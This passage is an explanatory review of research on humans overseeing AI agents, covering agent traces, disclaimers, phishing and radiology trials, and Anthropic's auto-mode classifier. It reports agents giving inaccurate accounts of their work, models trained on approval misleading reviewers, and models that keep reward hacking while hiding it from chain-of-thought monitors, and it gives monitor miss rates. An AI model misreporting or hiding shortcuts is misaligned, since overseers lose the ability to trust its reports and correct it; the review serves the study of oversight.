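An agent's trace is a much longer explanation than these. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people use one, in three studies with Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The screen shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

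In the opening study, participants had the agent do three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result.

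The pizza order went wrong in only one of nine attempts, but that case shows the problem most clearly. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the agent's log that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The aquarium job failed in ten of twelve attempts. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also found the traces long and repetitive, especially when they returned to one after doing something else.

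Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter presentations. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants, eight of whom had taken part before, used each presentation to judge finished answers. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification, which also took them longest. The tasks differed between presentations, which may explain some of the gap.

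Several people who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done the task the same way. But the flowchart showed little except the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. Others accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed evidence for everything they thought to check.

For the final experiment, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement or an assumption showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of wrong acceptances and rejections in the table are calculated from the published averages.

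| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when participants identified a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

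The redesign helped people find errors faster (effect size 0.65), but they didn't find any more of them. The small gain in accuracy (effect size 0.18) came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt gave them a reason to look again. With the redesigned trace, their confidence when they accepted wrong answers rose (effect size 0.85) to about the same level as for right answers, so they lost that warning sign.

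One likely reason is the ticks. The researchers prepared them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met it. The redesign made the agent's claims easier to find and read, but no more reliable. One participant remarked that the system seemed completely sure of every tick.

With 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the effect on speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two versions. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, so real users might miss more errors.

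### Expressed uncertainty

People might know which answers to doubt if each came with a measure of the system's certainty. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy.

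Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that they expressed doubt when confidence was low. This helps people tell good answers from bad instead of making them suspicious of every answer. It works only if the internal confidence is a fair guide to accuracy and the system expresses that confidence in what it writes, which the models did not do by default.

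The disappointing result for highlighting in the experiment by Bo and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because the highlighting expressed a different kind of uncertainty, marking individual words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A model may assign a low probability to a word because a synonym would fit equally well, and it may assign a high probability to a false number. Readers can't tell whether a red word marks uncertainty about the phrasing or about the claim. Participants who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than participants who saw plain advice did.

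An agent's statement of what it did not check may be more useful than its degree of confidence. If the agent says "I have not checked whether these files have a backup", the developer knows what to check. "I am 90% sure this is safe" doesn't identify the source of the doubt. Participants in the trace studies asked for something similar. They praised the list of assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other presentations conveyed confidence without good reason.

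### Disclaimers

Most AI products carry a fixed notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is the same for every output, so it doesn't indicate which outputs to doubt. It can help only by prompting people to check outputs or by changing how they read them.

The results on the law school questions suggest that a disclaimer sometimes helps. People who saw it were better at telling right advice from wrong, and when they followed the advice, their confidence rose less if it was wrong. A plausible explanation is that a reminder to check can help with a logic question, which contains everything needed to check an argument, while a photograph of a jar offers much less to check. But the result was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.04) and did not recur on the other task. Each person also saw the disclaimer just four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a permanent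 one.

More detailed warnings lower trust but do not necessarily improve judgment. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people either to see only "AI can make mistakes" or to read cards about specific risks of asking AI systems for health information. The cards lowered average trust from 3.1 to 2.7 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Among people who knew more about AI, those who read the cards were more confident than those who did not, but among people who dislike effortful thinking, they were less confident. Because the experiment measured only attitudes, it cannot show whether the cards improved people's decisions.

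Warning people about a system's purpose has had a larger effect. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Without a warning, their attitudes moved about 8 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. A short notice that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may select their facts cut this shift by 48%, without measurably reducing trust in AI in general. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect.

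This is good evidence that a few sentences can change how people treat a system's account. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because political questions have no agreed right answer and the chatbot was always arguing for a side. People may have resisted its sound arguments as much as its misleading ones, in which case the warning made them more reluctant to accept its arguments without making them better at telling which were sound.

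*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that a disclaimer can backfire by making a system seem honest. In an exploratory survey, 52 people rated short passages of advice about finance, health and AI, some with disclaimers in various positions. In their written comments, some took the disclaimer as a sign that the system was aware of its limits, and one said that this increased their confidence. The idea is plausible, and designers should test for it, but the survey did not measure any such increase in confidence. Its ratings of how much the disclaimer influenced people are also hard to trust, because participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one.

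### How training affects the account

Disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty don't change a system's account of its work, but training can, and not always for the better. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings are meant to measure quality, but a rater who can't detect an error will reward an answer that contains one.

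In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers, from before and after this kind of training. The answers were to questions about long reading passages or to programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but training it for approval had increased *b* in the formula above, the chance that something harmful looks safe.

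Wen's experiment provides evidence that rewarding approval from hurried reviewers can make errors harder to see, which is part of the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues predicted. The models were small by present standards. A company that trains on automatic checks as well as human ratings might see less of the effect, but it would still have to worry about whatever the checks don't cover.

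An agent's written reasoning may give overseers a way to check its account of its own work. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps sometimes include an explicit plan to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a second model reading this reasoning detected reward hacking in coding tasks far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor was weaker than the model it was monitoring.

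The OpenAI researchers also tried penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. A small amount of this pressure improved the model's behaviour. Under stronger pressure, the model kept taking shortcuts, but its reasoning no longer revealed them.

Google came across the same effect in 2026, in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

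Someone who judged this model by its reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair measure of how many the model took, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which points to the penalty as the cause of the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

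Leaving the reasoning alone is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate account. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to use openly available models to reproduce earlier experiments on cheating. The researchers used a common training penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour and is not aimed at whether the model admits to shortcuts. With this penalty, a model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

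Developers who read traces therefore need to give more weight to an admission of a shortcut, which is strong evidence because an agent seldom has reason to invent one, than to the absence of an admission. A trace without an admission is much weaker evidence that the agent took no shortcuts, and how weak depends on the agent's training, which its users can't observe. Developers who assume that such a trace rules out shortcuts make the same kind of omission error that Skitka's students made when their computer gave no alert.

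### Linking claims to evidence

The best response to these problems is to link each important claim in a report to evidence that the overseer can inspect and that the system did not write. In the pizza order, the claim that the cart held three items would link to the cart. For the deletion, the claim that the files are temporary would link to the file system's list of the folder's contents, and a claim that a copy exists would link to the backup service's records.

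Under the checking rule, this should work better than a more careful explanation because it raises *d*, the chance that a check reveals the harm. For the participant who ordered the pizza, rereading the log had a *d* of zero because the log was wrong. Looking at the cart had a *d* close to one, and a direct link would have cut the time needed to a second or two. Asking the agent whether it is sure is also quick, but its answer may repeat the original mistake.

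Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a tool that organises evidence in this way. It sorts the record of a coding session into units that each connect what the user asked for, what the agent did and what resulted, and it keeps the original text and location of every piece. The tool doesn't use a language model for the sorting, so it adds no new claims. The record includes the agent's messages, but also the results that other software returned when the agent ran a command.

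The researchers tested the tool on program code and on real coding sessions. For the code, they changed a program's behaviour in ways that contradicted its documentation but passed all its existing tests, much like the silent defects in the billing task. The sessions were ones in which the user had later objected to something the agent decided, such as a clean-up that threatened saved data the user wanted to keep. In most settings, the eight readers, all AI models, were better at spotting important decisions and locating evidence for them when they used the organised evidence than when they read the original material. But on the real sessions, no reader scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure. Sun and colleagues describe five cases in which the tool supported a person's review, but they did not measure whether people catch more errors with it.

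The trace studies give reasons for caution about that. The redesigned trace already linked requirements to screenshots, and people still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. Some participants who judged the earlier designs opened only one of several screenshots behind a claim, and others took the existence of evidence as proof. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. An unopened link may be worse than no link because it makes the claim look better supported than it is.

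Designers can reduce this risk by showing the evidence where it is short enough. A photograph of the cart next to the words "three items" requires no click and makes the contradiction hard to miss. Designers can also withhold the tick until something other than the agent has confirmed the claim. For the deletion, the interface could run the backup check itself and display "no backup found" regardless of what the agent had written. This would be more reliable than the agent's own statement of the consequences, but it works only for claims that ordinary software can test, such as whether a file exists or a payment went through. The claim "nothing else uses the folder" is harder to test, since a colleague may rely on the folder without leaving any trace on the machine.

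Linking each claim to evidence also doesn't show an overseer what the system left out. The aquarium report could have linked every price to a real page on the website and still been wrong, because the agent had never looked up what residents pay. An overseer could notice the missing price only if they already knew or suspected that residents pay a different one. In the final experiment, every participant thought that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

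## Whether expertise and training carry over to new cases

An overseer needs prior knowledge to notice what an agent's report leaves out, such as the residents' price at the aquarium. Employers try to ensure overseers have this knowledge by training them or choosing experienced people. Both depend on what Cranor calls knowledge transfer, since the next error will probably differ from the ones people learned on.

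People need to transfer very little from past learning when a warning appears at the moment of danger. If the interface displays "no backup exists for these files" beside the deletion request, the developer doesn't have to remember a lesson about backups or realise that it applies.

### Warnings and lessons in the same trial

The best evidence on this difference comes from phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested warnings and training on the same 14,733 employees of a large company. Over 15 months, the company sent each employee eight fake phishing emails. It randomly assigned them to see no warning on these emails, a short warning, or a detailed one that listed what was suspicious. It also randomly chose half of them to receive training if they fell for an email, in the form of a page that explained the clues they had missed and offered tips, a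 video and quizzes.

| Group | Clicks | Dangerous actions, such as entering a password |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 893 |
| No training page | 3,087 | 2,155 |
| Training page | 3,593 | 2,730 |

(Each warning group received about 39,000 emails, and each training group about 59,000.)

The short warning cut clicks by 64%, and the detailed one was not significantly better. The training page increased clicks by 16% and dangerous actions by 27%, and nobody knows why. Among the employees who answered a later questionnaire and remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, so some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack. But only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

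The trial somewhat overstates how well warnings work, because the company put them on every fake email and left them off the genuine messages that its filter classified as suspicious. A real filter misses some fake emails and flags some genuine ones. Software can also warn only about what it can detect, and employers train people to catch the rest.

### Why phishing training achieves so little

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a larger trial with a slightly better result. In 2023, UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw either a static training page or an interactive exercise, which either gave general advice or discussed the email they had just fallen for.

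On average, trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group (odds ratio 0.905, 95% interval 0.863 to 0.950). The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The benefit also varied between emails. A false alert about a login fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of trained employees, whereas the vacation email fooled around 30% of every group. Training also made no clear difference to the Outlook email, even though it was a typical phishing email, so how typical an email was does not seem to explain the variation.

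Even the small average benefit may not come from anything people learned. Ho and colleagues report that *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain's group, also found a small improvement from training, but that emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well.

Most participants in these trials hardly looked at the training material, so the results don't show that people are unable to learn to spot deception. More than half of the training sessions in the health system lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Employees also had to finish a separate annual course on security, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before. Because the comparison had no group without the course, it can't rule out a benefit that lasted all year without fading, although earlier studies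 found that gains on security quizzes disappear within months.

A third study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake phishing campaigns to examine whether experience with one email carries over to the next. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the researchers estimated that a click still raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, even though every click led to a training page.

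With the method that gave the higher figure, the increase was 4.1 points if the next email shared none of the previous one's tricks, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11.1 points if it used the same ones. If training had taught people to recognise the tricks, the increase should have been smaller when the tricks were repeated. But everyone who clicked received training, so the study cannot separate the effect of training from that of clicking. People who are always vulnerable to urgent messages would also produce this pattern, even if they had learned nothing.

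The trials are a strong argument against teaching people to spot errors of any kind through brief lessons given only after a failure. In a typical month, about 90% of the health system's employees received no training because they had not clicked, and many of them clicked later. The trials also show why any such programme needs a control group. When one email fools 2% of people and another fools 31%, a company can make its training look successful just by sending emails that are easier to spot. An employer who tests overseers with planted errors could be misled in the same way if the errors vary in difficulty. None of the three studies measured how often training led people to ignore genuine emails, so a fall in clicks could mean that people had become more suspicious of all emails.

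### Experienced radiologists

People should learn more from years of practice than from ten seconds on a web page. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

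| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists graded correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of those cases wrong. When the suggestion was right, the groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital therefore couldn't identify its best overseers by measuring their accuracy while the system is performing well.

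*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals because the researchers simulated the AI system and made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly without one.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. In half of the scans, the system had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

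The least experienced readers were the most easily misled by the system. Without it, they were certain that these harmless spots were not aneurysms 63% of the time, compared with 23% when the system had marked the spots. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, a change that could be due to chance, and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. But the least experienced readers also gained the most from the system. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

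With only three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that real experts resist false alarms, and even weaker evidence of whether they notice what a system has missed. Many of the readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they weren't very worried about missed aneurysms. Expertise also doesn't remove other reasons for deferring to a machine. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, in case of legal trouble.

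### Knowing the task and knowing the tool

Radiologists learned about scans over years of practice, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Developers can have experience with both programming and AI agents, but only programming experience seems to help them fix silent defects. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

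There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the correlation with skill was modest (0.34, *p* = 0.041). The study could easily have missed a small benefit from familiarity with agents. Still, the result makes sense, because finding the missing refunds in the billing program required thinking to test a refund. People who know how to write programs are more likely to think of such tests, while people who use an agent every day mainly learn what it usually gets right. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so they had little reason to seek help.

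Familiarity with a tool may be more useful before the work begins. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had learned what an agent tends to get wrong and what it almost always gets right, and used this to decide how much guidance to give it. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt their agents more often could reflect similar knowledge. Neither source shows that these users catch more errors.

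### The shortcuts of professional developers

Dhanorkar and colleagues chose 17 developers who should be good at overseeing agents. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed each developer for about an hour about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. The developers relied on four rules of thumb to review finished work and did not try to check everything.

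Developers carefully worked out a plan with the agent, then judged the result largely by that plan. One said he paid no attention to what the agent did between the plan and the result. This approach fails whenever the agent departs from the plan or carries it out badly. In the trace studies, people similarly accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

Reading test results is much quicker than reading code, but passing tests shows that code is correct only if the tests capture everything the designer wanted. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code at all if they did. That condition is hard to meet, and silent defects are by definition the errors that the tests miss.

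Developers looked for problems by skimming file lists, summaries and function names, and some asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through the program. Skimming can reveal that a file is missing but is unlikely to reveal that a function handles refunds wrongly, and the diagram may repeat the agent's own mistakes.

People sometimes assume that an agent is probably right about things they don't know well. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had read every line and that "they looked legit". In such cases people trust the agent most where they are least able to check it, although the results on programming skill suggest they should trust it least there.

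Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is less reassuring if the agents make the same mistakes, as agents that learned from similar material may well do. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on has only about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the second agent makes the same error in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, that chance is 6.5%, only about a third lower than with one agent.

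Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these rules necessary because the systems produce too much to review, but they did not measure how often the rules fail. The developers varied the rules with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks, for which shortcuts are safest. The interviews suggest that experts use their knowledge to decide what to check, and that they often limit how much they check.

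### Skills that fade

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer practise. If so, even knowledge that protects an overseer today may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, one of whom felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code.

The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published data from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out such growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients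 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A loss of skill would affect the doctors' oversight as well as their unaided work, because they need the same eye for adenomas to notice what the system misses. But the study was observational, and it compared different patients at different times. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even when doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the rate before AI arrived. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the system's help, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients.

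Three months is also a short time to lose a skill developed over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less watchful because they were used to a system that pointed out growths, which would be easier to reverse. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then have them all work without it.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade sooner than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan their instruments well, although many rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds wandered less while the automation was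 flying kept these mental skills better. This matters for overseers because judging and diagnosing are the skills they need most.

People who start out with AI may never acquire the skills. In a randomised experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without one scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it doesn't show how using AI affects skills over a career.

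### Practice that might help

Telling people which errors they missed is the most promising form of practice. Participants in the coding study fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results. The clearest improvement was in recognising a defect, which they did in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. The increase in relevant checks was too small to rule out chance.

But everyone received the feedback, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from a second round of practice. One participant said that learning of a failure "made me think there might be a trap", which sounds more like suspicion than skill. Suspicion is useful when a third of the tasks contain a hidden defect, but much less useful at work, where such defects may be rarer.

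Telling people when they succeed may help keep them involved. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. But the researchers counted people as having received positive feedback only if they had made a correct report, rather than comparing the full randomly assigned groups. Those people may have been keener to report from the start.

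Interactive exercises seem to work better than reading. In the health system's trial, employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had opened one and left. Ho and colleagues doubt that this only reflects the kind of person who finishes an exercise, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. That argument is not conclusive, because an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish than a page with a button at the bottom, so the people who finish one may be more conscientious.

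Practising on varied errors seems sensible because people who have seen only one kind may learn its surface features. Hydari and colleagues recommend varying the tricks from one fake email to the next. They found that a click on one email was less likely to lead to a click on the next when the two were different, but this does not show that people trained on varied emails do better on new ones.

An employer could test whether training carries over by using planted errors. One group of developers would practise on many kinds of error, such as deleted data, leaked passwords and missing requirements, while another would practise for just as long on one kind. After each attempt, both groups would learn what they had missed. The final test would mix kinds of error that neither group had practised on with plenty of sound work, because developers who had merely become more suspicious would also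 reject good code.

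## Whether routine review should be taken away from individuals

If training prepares overseers so poorly for unfamiliar errors, the developer may be the wrong person to decide about `data/cache`. Some who accept this would let software judge routine actions and call on people only for rare, weighty decisions. Others would make institutions prove that a system is fit for use before anyone has to oversee it. Opponents of both proposals reply that it is hard to replace a person who knows the situation and is accountable for the outcome.

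### Letting software handle the routine

Early antivirus programs asked users what to do about every virus they found, and later ones repaired or isolated infected files without asking. Cranor gives this as an example of when to remove the person, because software would probably decide better and most users know nothing that would improve the decision. She would keep people for decisions that depend on context a computer can't easily take into account, or on policies with too many special cases to program.

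In August 2026, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Code. New sessions on its individual and team plans now start in "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other apps.

The classifier is a language model. In the design Anthropic described earlier in 2026, edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without review. For other actions, a fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

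The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. In the running example, the agent could not affect the classifier's decision by claiming that the files were temporary. But the classifier would not receive a list of the folder's contents either, so it would be missing the same fact the developer was missing. Anthropic has begun to fill such gaps. The classifier now receives information about whether a program's code has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

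Anthropic's evidence favours the change, although the company is judging its own product. In its study of paid testers, the classifier blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in that mode, even if the classifier had prevented nothing.

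In an outside test, none of 720 attacks using hidden malicious instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against the same models without it.

An earlier evaluation allows a rougher but more useful comparison. In it, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, counting a needless refusal as 1 unit of harm and a harmful approval as 50.

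| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseer | 2 | 10 | 110 |
| Classifier | 3.4 | 3.9 | 174 |
| Inattentive overseer | 19 | 27 | 977 |

The classifier is about as sensitive as the careful overseer (both have a *d′* of 3.6) but needs more evidence before it flags an action. Whether it is an improvement therefore depends almost entirely on which of the two people it replaces. Anthropic similarly calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that other people depend on).

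That exception matters because the two ways of choosing which actions people review catch different errors. If people review only what the classifier blocks, they see about 17 harmful requests and 4 harmless ones out of the 1,000. This is far easier than watching for rare faults, since four in five of the cases are harmful, but they can only overturn false alarms. They never see the three or four harmful requests that the classifier missed. To catch those, people have to review some of the actions that the classifier allowed, chosen by how much damage they could do. Harmful requests are rare among these, so people are again watching for rare faults, though over far fewer decisions.

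### Moving the duty to institutions

Governments use algorithms to help decide whom to release before trial, who receives benefits and which families to investigate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require that the official's involvement be "meaningful".

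Green argues that people can't do what the policies require, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and seldom know which they are doing. Green also argues that the policies lend legitimacy to algorithms that governments perhaps should not be using at all, because they offer a safeguard that doesn't work. Requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't help much, since the usual ways of making it meaningful, such as explanations and training, have unreliable effects.

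Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one for that decision and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review the justification and approve or reject it through a democratic process. By this standard, a company could not count developers' approvals as a safeguard until it had tested whether developers catch harmful commands.

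The experiments on attention, comprehension and trust give Green's first claim a good deal of support. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we would need to know whether agencies would have rejected or improved their algorithms if they couldn't have promised human oversight. It remains relevant because, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, American policymakers are adopting a person in the loop as the safeguard almost by default.

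Institutions, like individuals, can approve things out of habit, and they can't foresee everything a flexible system will do. Mitchell and colleagues argue for oversight during operation because nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, and testing many of them costs more than most organisations can afford. But institutions are better than individuals at examining thousands of decisions together, with nobody waiting for an answer.

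### Where the blame goes

An overseer who can't prevent a failure can still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. In a car this protects the driver, but blaming the nearest operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the level of cooling water directly, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on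 human error in a front-page headline.

Aviation rules can put the blame on the pilot even without newspaper coverage. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

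Elish does not claim that operators are blameless or that they always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and months of investigation had traced it to the manufacturer's software before the public heard of it. So operators seem most likely to take the blame when an accident is sudden and public and they visibly did something wrong.

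The death in Tempe fits that description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, although the company had designed the operator's job and delayed the car's braking. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What a person adds

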